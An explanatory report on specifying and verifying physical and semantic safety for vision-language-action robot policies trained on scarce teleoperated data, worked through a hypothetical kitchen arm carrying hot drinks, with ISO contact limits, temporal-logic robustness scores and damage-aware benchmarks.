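# Specifying and verifying safe behaviour for robots trained on scarce physical data

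## How these robots are trained and why hazards are rare in their data

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into its next action. Engineers used to build policies from separate programs for perception, planning and control, and they could inspect each one. Many newer robots instead use one large neural network, trained first on web images and text and later on recordings of robots at work. Such a robot can attempt an instruction like "clear the table" in a kitchen it has no map of. But no line of code specifies what it will avoid doing near a person, and its training recordings contain almost no accidents. Making it safe means specifying what it must never do, training it accordingly, limiting its movements while it runs, and collecting enough evidence to judge whether these measures worked.

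### From web pages to arm movements

Training usually starts with a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Its developers train it on captioned pictures, web pages and descriptions of videos. Given a photograph of a kitchen, a VLM can name the mug and may well mention that it is steaming. It can't pick the mug up, because it outputs only text.

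Developers continue the training on robot data until the network outputs movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy, usually built from a VLM, that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) dates the first one, RT-2, to July 2023. RT-2 wrote its movements as text tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. Most leading systems now attach a separate movement module that refines random numbers in a few steps into a short sequence of future actions, called an "action chunk". In one simulated set-up in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the network predicted 16 actions at a time, and the robot carried out eight of them before the network computed the next chunk. If someone's hand enters the path of a robot that works this way just after the last image, the robot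 continues the actions already under way without taking the hand into account.

The last stage adapts the model to one robot and its tasks, usually using data from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly. In the procedure that *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes, the operator moves a set of controls, the arm follows, and a computer records the arm's state and the camera images. During training, the network receives one recorded moment and predicts the next actions. The training program compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

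Training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations goes by the name of imitation learning. Most VLAs use its plainest form, behaviour cloning, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the objective. In slightly simplified notation:

loss = − average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, ℓ)

Here π is the policy, ℓ is the instruction, o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to moment t, and aₜ is the action the operator took at that moment. The expression π(…) is the probability the policy assigns to the operator's action, so the loss falls as this probability rises.

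The formula has no term for harm, so it penalises a deviation that tips over a cup no more than an equally improbable deviation in empty air. It also sums only over recorded moments. If no demonstration contains a child's hand beside a hot mug, this stage of training does not directly teach the arm what to do in that situation, and its behaviour there will depend on how the network generalises from everything else it has learned.

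After training, developers measure the policy's success rate, which is the share of rollouts that accomplish the task. A rollout is one complete attempt, simulated or real.

There are alternatives to this recipe. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a "world action model" that predicts how the scene will change as well as what to do. The robotics company Generalist trained its model, GEN-1, from scratch on recordings of people (*GEN-1*, April 2026). General-purpose models can also control a robot directly. Yu and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manipulated objects usefully, although its repeated reasoning made each decision slow and costly. GEN-1 and GR00T 2 still get their best results after a few demonstrations of the task, so the questions about what those demonstrations contain apply to them too.

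### How much data there is

Potter puts the training text of the largest AI models at tens of trillions of tokens, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. People wrote nearly all of that text for other reasons, but someone has to make each robot demonstration for training, with a robot present.

DROID, an open collection that many academic groups use, holds about 76,000 demonstrations and 350 hours of data (*VLA-Δ*, 2026). ABC-130K, one of the largest open collections, has 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours (*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, 2026). Some developers have more data. Kadam and Parsa list about 10,000 hours for π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA.

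Text can be crudely compared with hours of robot data by converting it to reading time. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so ten trillion tokens would take 500 million hours to read, which is 25,000 times the robot data behind LingBot-VLA. The exact ratio means little, because an hour of video and joint angles carries more raw information than an hour of reading. There is a similar but smaller imbalance between web video and robot data. GR-2, another model that Kadam and Parsa cover, learned from 38 million web video clips and then from about 40,000 robot trajectories, a ratio of nearly a thousand to one.

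Developers have tried to fill the gap with recordings of people. Generalist collected over half a million hours from people wearing recording devices, and its pretraining data contain no robots. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained on 100,000 hours of trajectories from handheld grippers, compared with 7,200 hours it recorded on its own robots in real homes. Recordings of people are cheaper and cover far more places. They probably help less with physical safety than their size suggests, because video of a human hand doesn't show how fast a particular robot arm can stop, or how hard its elbow pushes when it hits someone's ribs.

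The final adaptation takes far less data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it adapts to a new two-armed robot body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Episodes in ABC-130K average about 95 seconds, and 200 demonstrations of that length would total a little over five hours.

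A model that "adapts" to a new robot can still fail often. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists success rates for two robot bodies that were new to the model in this last stage of training. As the hours of data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate.

Other developers report higher success rates from less data. GEN-1 reached 99% on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each. GR00T 2 averaged 71% across 50 tasks with a single demonstration per task, and 95% with five. Yu and colleagues compared VLMs of different sizes as the basis for a policy, with the same movement module on top. In simulation, the largest model (552 billion parameters) succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, slightly more often than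 a 2-billion-parameter model did after 50.

Learning from fewer demonstrations makes it easier to build a robot that works, but the effect on safety is more mixed. Five demonstrations can be enough to teach a task and still show almost nothing about how it can go wrong. The fewer demonstrations a team needs for a high success rate, the fewer it will record, and the less likely any of them is to show what to do when someone bumps the arm.

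### Why accidents hardly appear

Some of the rarity is just the rarity of accidents. The rest comes from how people collect the data.

Operators avoid trouble, for a start. A competent one slows down before the mug gets near the edge of the counter, and the recording then shows an ordinary delivery. The danger that the operator had in mind leaves little trace. The setting matters as well: Potter mentions data-collection factories full of people who do nothing all day but teleoperate robots, and there are presumably no toddlers in them. (Demonstrations have subtler biases too, which depend on who records them and how.)

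Developers then filter the data. Potter believes only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful for training. For its pretraining set, *VLA-Δ* kept trajectories that clearly showed progress on the task. *BiDex-100* (2026), a benchmark for two-handed manipulation, comes with 8,080 simulated, "success-validated" episodes. The release consists of successes even though dropping an object in simulation breaks nothing.

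This habit makes sense because behaviour cloning copies whatever it receives, so an unlabelled recording of a spilled drink trains the robot to spill drinks. Failed attempts only became useful once developers found ways to mark them as failures. Kadam and Parsa describe two Physical Intelligence models, from November 2025 and April 2026, that do this by also giving the policy an indication during training of how good each episode or action was. The November model learned from its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. This helps, but most of those failures were presumably botched folds and crooked boxes, and thousands of them may not include a single injury.

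A team also can't simply record the accidents missing from its data, because recording a robot arm pouring hot coffee over someone's wrist would mean burning a person. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that exploration during training can damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure people nearby. They also say that safety for VLAs lags partly because detailed data on failures and near misses in contact is scarce.

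Simulation can supply examples of hazards that are rare in physical data, since a simulated burn hurts nobody and a computer can repeat it ten thousand times. But a policy may behave differently on the physical robot than it does in simulation, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. If the simulated mug is a little less slippery than the real one, a grip that never fails in simulation may fail in the kitchen.

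A policy won't necessarily behave badly in situations its demonstrations don't cover. The web has plenty of writing about scalds and sharp knives, and some of that knowledge may carry over from the VLM into the robot's movements, though experiments are needed to find out how much. Policies also improvise. Generalist reports that GEN-1 recovered from situations well outside its training data and did things nobody had trained it to do, such as reaching for falling objects. The company counts this as a strength and at times a liability. Catching a falling sponge is helpful, but lunging after a falling mug of tea with a person on the other side of it could be much worse than letting it drop.

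### Success and two kinds of safety

Most robot benchmarks measure only whether the robot completes its task. If someone at a kitchen table asks a robot arm for a cup of tea, the robot succeeds when the cup arrives on the table, regardless of what else happens along the way.

Physical safety means keeping force, speed, distance, heat and stability within limits. The arm might deliver the tea but swing its elbow hard into the person's shoulder on the way. That rollout would complete the task but violate physical safety. Zhang and colleagues describe limits on the size of a force, how quickly it changes, and its impulse, which is the force added up over the time it acts. Sensors can measure all of these without the robot having to recognise the tea.

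Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are physically feasible but harmful because of what they mean in context. For example, a robot arm asked to give tea to a two-year-old could carry the cup slowly, hold it level and touch nobody, keeping every force and speed within its limits. The action would still be harmful because of who receives the cup, just as it would be if the robot handed a knife to a baby.

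Semantic and physical safety sometimes overlap. A limit on the temperature of a cup is physical, but the right limit depends on whether an adult or a child will hold it, and the robot has to recognise which. The two still need different remedies. In the model card, Google DeepMind recommends that a separate reasoning model above the VLA handle semantic safety and that low-level controllers handle collision avoidance, balance and force, with additional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

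A safety constraint, of either kind, is a condition that must hold whether or not the task succeeds. The hazard rate is the share of rollouts (or the number per hour) in which the robot violates one, and the success rate doesn't determine it. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* puts typical published success rates at around 80–90% in controlled tests, and notes that a failure might mean freezing up, breaking something fragile or colliding with a person. A robot that fails by freezing could have a poor success rate and a hazard rate near zero. The example of the elbow in the shoulder shows that a robot could also have a high success rate and a high hazard rate.

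### The kitchen arm

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a team wants a robot arm to carry hot drinks and hand objects to people in a kitchen. The team adapts a pretrained VLA with 200 teleoperated demonstrations. It also has a simulator of the kitchen and a budget of 100 trials on the real arm. The concern here is accidents and misjudged requests; deliberate attacks on the robot are a separate problem.

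Suppose that once in every 1,000 deliveries, a person reaches across the arm's path while it is carrying a full mug. Even on the generous assumption that all 200 demonstrations are deliveries recorded under everyday conditions, the expected number of recordings that contain this hazard is 0.2, and the chance that none of them contains it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. But a household that asks for 20 drinks a day would encounter it about once every 50 days. The hundred real trials are also too few to establish by themselves that a hazard is rare.

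The team first sets safety requirements for the arm that someone can check. It then examines the demonstrations and what they leave out, and tests how much safety judgment the pretrained model already has. Next, it simulates hazards, trains the arm under constraints, and limits the arm's actions while it runs. Finally, the team estimates how often the arm still violates a constraint and decides whether the evidence is good enough to let the arm hand anyone a hot drink.

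## Writing safety requirements that can be checked

The kitchen team might start by writing that the arm must be careful with hot drinks. People would understand this requirement, but two testers watching the same rollout could disagree about whether the arm met it. For testers to agree, the requirement has to specify something they can observe, the limit on it, and the situations in which the limit applies. Some hazards, such as handing the wrong object to the wrong person, are hard to express this way.

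### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis. For each way the machine could hurt someone, they record the source of the harm, who it could reach, and how severe and likely the injury would be. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition leaves the general procedure to another standard, ISO 12100, but lists 22 tasks for the analysis to cover, from commissioning to disposal, up from ten in the 2011 edition.

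No standard can supply a complete list of hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) explains that the sources of harm are often unique to each installation. It notes that a hot metal bolt is a small load but harmful, while a box of paper tissues is larger but harmless.

When the kitchen robot carries a full, open mug of water just off the boil, the water is more dangerous than the arm. It could scald the person who asked for the drink, anyone who leans across the counter, or a small child whose face is about level with the mug. An adult with a splashed hand might need only cold running water, but the same mug spilled over a toddler's face and chest could put the child in hospital and leave permanent scars.

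To estimate the likelihood of a scald, assume as before that someone reaches across the arm's path once in 1,000 deliveries, which is about seven times a year at 20 drinks a day. Suppose the arm hits the person on one in ten of those occasions, and half of the collisions put hot water on skin. (Both fractions are guesses, which the team would have to replace with measurements.) The household would then have a scald a little more often than once every three years, and 10,000 such households would have about ten a day.

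| Source of harm | Who could be hurt | Severity | Likelihood | Draft requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water spills when the arm hits someone | Anyone reaching across | Scald, possibly serious | About seven reaches a year | Move slowly when a person is near |
| The arm presses a hand against the counter | Someone working beside it | Pain or bruising | Unknown | Keep contact force below a limit |
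| The arm leaves a hot mug at the counter's edge | Whoever knocks it off later | Scald | Unknown | Put mugs at least 10 cm from the edge |
| The arm gives a hot mug to a child | The child | Severe scald | Depends on the household | Never release a hot mug to a child |

The mug at the edge is easy to miss, because the rollout ends successfully before anyone gets hurt.

Some changes to the task should come before any requirement on the policy. For example, putting a lid on the cup or using water at drinking temperature makes a collision much less serious, however the neural network behaves. The requirements then cover the remaining risk.

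### Limits on force, speed and distance

The simplest requirement is a number with a unit. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on the force and pressure of contact between robots and people for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 retains these values.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly and steadily on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification sets the limit at no less than twice the sustained value, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, the acceptable strain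 is either the onset of pain or the onset of minor injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk.

A force limit only helps a controller once someone has converted it into a speed. The conversion treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring standing for soft tissue. As the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force peaks, and the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before impact and μ combines the two masses:

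μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max / √(kμ)

Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 10 kg and the full mug 0.5 kg. ISO/TS 15066 approximates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load, which is 5.5 kg here, and gives a human forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. For illustration, take a sustained force limit of 160 N and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m. If the impact is brief and the forearm is free to recoil, the limit doubles to 320 N and the arm may move at about 1.3 m/s. If the arm traps the forearm against the counter, the forearm can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which the specification doesn't do explicitly. With that assumption and the sustained limit, the highest allowed speed falls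 to 0.34 m/s, about a quarter of the speed allowed when the forearm can recoil.

For a given pressure limit, the permissible speed is also proportional to the contact area. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 bars sharp shapes from the robot's surface. A manufacturer can round off a gripper, but a kitchen knife has to stay sharp, so an arm holding one needs a separate rule about where the blade points.

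These limits are easy to check. A tester can drive the arm into a gauge, read the force and compare it with the limit, and a second tester should get about the same result. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition makes such measurements compulsory for applications that allow contact. ISO (2023) has published a test method that covers the instrument, its calibration and where to measure.

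Other limits apply before contact. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, lists a mandatory "reduced speed" function that holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less. Separation limits keep the robot far enough away that it has time to react. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula from the specification:

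S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h and S_r are the distances the person and the robot travel before the robot reacts, and S_s is the distance the robot needs to stop. C is how far a body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. When no sensor tracks the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s beyond half a metre and 2.0 m/s closer in.

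If the kitchen arm moves at 0.6 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to react, the person moves 0.48 m in that time and the arm moves 0.18 m. Bricher and Müller's better camera methods located body parts to within about 15 cm in depth at ranges under 4 m. Adding that error to the two distances gives about 0.81 m, before the arm has begun to brake.

ISO 10218-2 excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover the kitchen arm. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and their pain thresholds may be too high for a child or a frail grandparent. The limits are approximate even for adults. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the limits and became unbearable above them. A revision of the biomechanical data began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards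 body DIN.

The team can still use the numbers as a starting point and add a margin. But the contact limits don't cover heat, and a push too gentle to injure anyone by itself can still spill boiling water on someone.

### Sets of allowed states

Limits on single quantities don't capture the fact that tilting a mug is fine when the water is cold. The team can combine conditions by describing the robot and its surroundings with a list of measurements, called the state, and marking out which states it allows. For the mug, the state could consist of the tilt θ, the water temperature T and the distance d from the mug to the nearest person. With thresholds chosen for illustration, the allowed set might be:

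{ (θ, T, d) : T ≤ 50 °C, or both θ ≤ 10° and d ≥ 0.2 m }

The arm may then tilt lukewarm water freely, but it has to hold hot water nearly level and away from people. In practice it would put a hot drink on the table instead of into someone's hand. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, proposes a requirement of the same kind: zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. (Engineers can also infer a set from data instead of writing it by hand.)

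Given the measurements, a computer can check each moment of a rollout against the set. But some requirements depend on the order of events, which a state like this one doesn't record. For example, the arm may have to wait for someone to grip a mug before letting go. Engineers can add timers and flags to the state, but with more than a few, the set becomes hard to read.

An arm can also be inside the allowed set but unable to stop before it leaves. If the mug is 21 cm from someone's hand and moving towards it at 1 m/s, the state is still allowed, but the arm may be unable to stop in the remaining centimetre. Any run-time system that enforces the set has to start braking earlier.

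As Zanella and colleagues note, a robot that stays switched off satisfies every safety limit. The team therefore also has to require the arm to do useful work, such as delivering a drink.

### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens when. The version that suits robots, signal temporal logic, works on measured quantities. It joins simple comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and adds phrases such as "always" and "eventually, within two seconds". Take the rule "whenever a person is within 0.5 m, stay below 0.25 m/s". With d now the distance from the arm to the nearest person and v the arm's speed, it becomes:

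always ( d < 0.5 → v < 0.25 )

The arrow means "implies", so the rule places no limit on speed when nobody is near.

A formula like this gives a pass or a fail, but a near miss and a comfortable pass deserve different scores. The robustness score, written ρ, measures how far a trajectory is from the boundary between passing and failing. It is positive for a pass and negative for a fail, and these rules define it:

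- For a comparison such as v < 0.25, ρ is the margin, 0.25 − v.
- For "not A", ρ is the score of A with its sign reversed.
- For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of the two scores, and for "A or B" it is the larger.
- For "always A", ρ is the smallest score A gets at any moment, and for "eventually A" it is the largest.

"If a person is near, then be slow" has the same meaning as "nobody is near, or the arm is slow". The score at each moment is therefore the larger of d − 0.5 and 0.25 − v, and the score of the whole rollout is the smallest of these values. For a two-second stretch of a delivery:

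| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 0.5 | 0.25 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The smallest value is −0.02, so the rollout breaks the rule. This happens at one second, when the arm is moving at 0.30 m/s with a person 0.48 m away. The arm began to slow down, but too late. If it had reached 0.20 m/s by then, the whole rollout would have scored 0.05.

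A program can also use the score to search for failures by making small changes to a scene and keeping the ones that lower the score. It couldn't do this with only a pass or fail result.

The score mixes metres with metres per second, so a team would normally rescale the two margins before comparing them. Because it reflects only the worst moment, an arm that was too fast for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that was equally too fast for a minute. The score is also only as accurate as the measurements. At two seconds the camera measures the person's distance as 0.60 m, but with an error of 15 cm, the true distance could be 0.45 m and the true score at that moment −0.05.

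Temporal logic can also express deadlines and sequences, such as "if a hand enters the path, stop within 0.3 seconds" or "keep hold of the mug until the person has gripped it for one second". But every formula depends on a program to supply the values of its terms. Measuring d is difficult, and it is harder to decide whether the person is a child, as the last row of the hazard table requires.

### Why nobody can list every semantic rule

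Suppose the team tries to list what the arm must never hand to whom. They might start by ruling out knives for babies, then add scissors and the vegetable peeler, whole grapes for a toddler, and a full glass for someone whose hands shake. The list also needs exceptions. The arm should hand a knife, handle first, to an adult who is cooking, but perhaps not while the adult is holding a baby. Three hundred objects, ten kinds of recipient and twenty kinds of circumstance would make 60,000 combinations. Nearly all of them are harmless, but there are too many to read through to find the dangerous ones.

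Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that robots need safety measures that take context into account. Chatbots are trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, more or less regardless of the situation. A robot more often gets a reasonable request that becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), senior author George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto a hand. Barez, a co-author, adds that the kettle's tilt, flow and path can be identical in both cases.

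A fixed rule could cover the kettle if the team added the position of every hand to the state and forbade pouring when one is under the spout. Fixed rules are harder to write when the harm depends on who somebody is, what they are about to do, or what the household would consider normal. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, point out that even a hallway may call for different driving when it is crowded or when there is an emergency. A fixed speed limit would have to be low enough for the crowd, which would make the robot needlessly slow in an empty building.

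How much this matters depends on how narrow the job is. A dozen written conditions might cover most of the danger from an arm that only carries drinks along one counter. The kitchen arm also hands people whatever they ask for, so its list of conditions has no obvious end.

Robey and colleagues recommend giving the AI clearer written rules, adding safety checks at several stages of the system, and training on data that includes safety information. They support these recommendations mostly with argument and examples, so they don't establish how much safer the three measures together would make a robot.

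### Letting a model write the rules

If people can't list every rule, a model might draft the list. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to judge whether an action is acceptable.

The researchers generated rules from images of real scenes and merged them into shorter constitutions. They then amended the rules automatically using counterfactuals, which are imagined situations where following a rule as written would give a bad result. For example, a hypothetical rule, "never hand anyone a sharp object", would stop the arm from helping a cook. An amendment might permit the handover to an adult who asks for the object, as long as the handle points towards them. The amended rule is longer but closer to what people want.

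The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Its questions draw on visual scenes and on hospital reports of human injuries. The injury reports are a useful source, because hospitals record the accidents that robot demonstrations leave out. (A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, extends the benchmark.)

With its best generated constitution, a model reached an "alignment rate" of 84.3%, meaning its judgments matched human labels that often. This figure averages 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% in an "adversary" mode. Normal use is the relevant condition for accidents and misjudged requests. In that condition, the model matched the labels 83.6% of the time without a constitution, so the written rules added about four percentage points and removed a quarter of the disagreements. That is a real improvement, but most of the agreement was already present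 without the rules.

The remaining 12.3% is the rate of disagreement on the benchmark, not the rate at which a robot would cause harm. A disagreement can mean that the model approved something dangerous or that it objected to something harmless, and only the first would hurt anyone. The benchmark tests only judgments about situations, so a policy could answer every question correctly and still spill tea when controlling a robot. The questions also concentrate on hazards, whereas most requests in a kitchen are for ordinary things like a spoon.

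### Checking a rule written in words

The main objection to constitutions is that nobody can verify them the way they can verify a numerical limit. A tester can check a force limit with a gauge, but checking "do not give dangerous objects to vulnerable people" requires somebody to decide which objects are dangerous and which people are vulnerable. If another AI model makes that decision, it may make the same mistakes as the robot. A rule that produced the right answer in a thousand situations may still fail in the next one, because there is no boundary anyone can inspect for whom the model counts as "vulnerable".

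Sermanet and colleagues see it as an advantage of constitutions that people can read and modify them. When an arm does something foolish, a team can find the missing exception and add it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. But the robot may still not follow a rule that people can read. Barez concludes that some layers of protection should work even when the AI is wrong, and suggests a physical emergency brake in addition to the zones around people.

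Numerical limits are less reliable than they look, however, when they depend on a camera. The condition d < 0.5 is exact, but a neural network may estimate d, and Bricher and Müller found poses in which one of their methods failed to detect a person at all. They could still check each position estimate against a motion-capture system, whereas a judgment that something is "vulnerable" can only be checked against the opinions of people who won't always agree.

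A practical compromise is to split the rule. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "action safety" from "decision safety", which roughly match physical and semantic safety. They argue for separate safety modules that engineers can verify independently. Ravichadran and colleagues' system has a similar division. It reasons about the context while the robot runs, then enforces the resulting constraint.

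For the hot mug and the child, one component could estimate the probability that the person reaching for the mug is a child. A second, much simpler component would keep the gripper closed whenever that probability is above 1% and the water is hotter than 45 °C. Both thresholds are illustrative, and the arm would also need a safe place to put the mug down. Testers can check the second component exhaustively because it has only two inputs. The first component will sometimes be wrong, but the team can measure how often it gives a child a probability below 1%.

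## Collecting teleoperated demonstrations and finding what they leave out

The kitchen team can check its 200 demonstrations against the requirements before training. Behaviour cloning copies how the operator moved, and some of those movements result from the equipment rather than from any judgment about safety. The arm can also learn the wrong thing from a recording that looks careful, because the camera missed something or a relevant situation never arose during recording.

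### Force the operator can't feel

A person handing someone a mug can feel the other person take its weight, but most people who do this through a robot can't. In a typical low-cost system, the operator moves a small "leader" arm, a computer sends the leader's joint positions to the robot, and the operator gets only video back. If the operator moves the leader to a position that would put the gripper inside the counter, the robot's motors keep pushing the gripper towards that position, and the operator feels no resistance.

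*Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (Yamane, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this one-way control with a system that sends position and force in both directions. When an operator wiped a whiteboard, the mismatch between the forces on the two arms was about 15 times as large with one-way control.

It is less clear that feeling the force changes what operators do. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2025) added force feedback to GELLO, a 3D-printed leader arm that costs under $300, by making its motors resist when the robot touched something. Twenty volunteers used the arm to erase two crosses from a whiteboard. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly with and without the feedback, although the few who knew robots preferred having it. The researchers didn't compare how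 hard people pressed, which is what matters for safety.

In a second experiment, the policy received force information. Each task had 22 training demonstrations and 45 rollouts for each type of input.

| Task | Success with position only | Success with position and force |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer (real) | 62% | 93% |
| Erase a whiteboard (real) | 24% | 36% |
| Open a door (simulated) | 96% | 100% |
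| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 60% | 42% |

The drawer failures all came from a poor grip on the handle. The policy with force data gripped again when it pulled and met no resistance, but the one without force data never recovered. Yamane and colleagues found a similar effect when an arm had to spin a nut with its finger. The arm failed all five trials without force data and succeeded in all five with it. In the failed trials, it often stopped where the gripper covered the nut in the overhead image, because the view just before contact looked almost the same as the view during contact.

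Both experiments measured success but not safety. An arm that opens more drawers might also yank them harder, and neither team measured that. Force data could still plausibly help with handovers, since a camera often can't show whether someone has a firm grip on a mug.

The team can log force during every demonstration and compare the peak with the contact limit. If the arm has no force sensor, they can estimate force from the motors and calibrate the estimate by pressing the arm against a force gauge.

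### Delay and awkward controls

If the video reaches the operator 0.15 seconds after the camera captures it, and the operator takes another 0.25 seconds to react, the recording pairs each image with an action that responds to the scene 0.4 seconds earlier. A policy that copies these pairs will start braking 0.4 seconds after a hand appears, and a mug moving at 0.6 m/s will travel 24 cm in that time. The policy's computing time and the rest of the action chunk already under way add to this delay. To measure the delay, the team can lower a piece of card in front of the gripper and count the frames until the arm slows.

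The controls affect the path as well as the timing. Sujit and colleagues note that gamepads and similar devices steer only the gripper and leave the positions of the other joints underspecified. Software has to choose those positions, so the operator may not know where the elbow is going. An elbow that misses a bystander's shoulder in a recording may have done so by luck. A leader arm with the same joints as the robot avoids most of this problem. If the team used any other device, it can replay the recordings in simulation and measure how close every part of the arm came to people.

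Operators may also slow down everywhere because the robot is hard to steer. In Yamane and colleagues' tests of fast swings, the robot's position error was about three times as large under one-way control as with their system. If the operator moves at the same slow speed whether or not anyone is near, the policy has no example of slowing down for a person, even though the demonstrations seem safe. A developer who later speeds up the arm to make it useful will speed it up near people too. The team should therefore compare speeds with and without someone nearby, not just check the average.

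### When a successful demonstration causes damage

Developers usually keep only the demonstrations that complete the task. Suppose an operator is guiding a robot to deliver a drink when a child runs into the kitchen, so the operator puts the mug back on the counter and waits. A filter deletes the recording because the drink never arrives, although it may be the most useful one of the day. The same filter would keep a recording in which the robot delivered the drink but knocked over a glass on the way.

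Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, built a way to separate success from damage in simulation. Their software gives every tracked object, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls with damage. An object made of several rigid parts has the health of its most damaged part. For mechanical damage, the software adds up the contact forces on a part and splits them into a component along its acceleration, F∥, and a component across it, F⊥. Impacts mostly produce F∥, while squeezing something that can't move mostly produces F⊥. The damage at each time step is:

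damage = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

Here α and β set how sensitive the object is to each component, E is the load it can take without damage, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. A wineglass has α = 1, E = 15 and Λ = 100, so an impact of 16 newtons along its acceleration destroys it in one step. The same impact does not damage a coffee cup, which has E = 150.

Heat and liquid also reduce an object's health, in proportion to how far its temperature goes outside a tolerated range or how far the amount of liquid touching it exceeds a threshold. The researchers set all these parameters by hand and describe the result as an approximation of real damage. None of the 21 task designs gives people a health value, so the benchmark counts water spilled on a laptop as damage but has no way to measure a person being scalded.

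The team recorded demonstrations of five tasks: shelving a cereal box among fragile objects, lifting an egg, adding wood to a fire, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a counter. For half of the recordings, operators saw live health bars, and damaged objects turned red. The bars also covered objects outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle that had fallen behind furniture. (The paper gives inconsistent totals for the demonstrations; its counts for each task add up to 360.)

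The researchers then trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with the health display
- only those recorded without it
- all of them except episodes in which any object's health fell below 95
- all of them except individual time steps that led to damage within the next eight steps

They ran each policy 30 times per task and counted both completions and safe completions, in which every object also stayed above 95. The wiping policy trained on all the data completed the task every time, but safely only 35% of the time. The hazard in that task is pressing too hard, which an operator who can't feel force would miss. Across the five tasks, the three versions that used health information completed the tasks safely substantially more often, with little drop in overall completion.

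A related experiment shows what a mixed dataset can do. Balaji and colleagues cloned a policy for moving a glass of water from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always completed the task, but only 20% of its attempts were safe, well below the share of safe demonstrations. (Further training with a penalty for damage raised that to 100%.)

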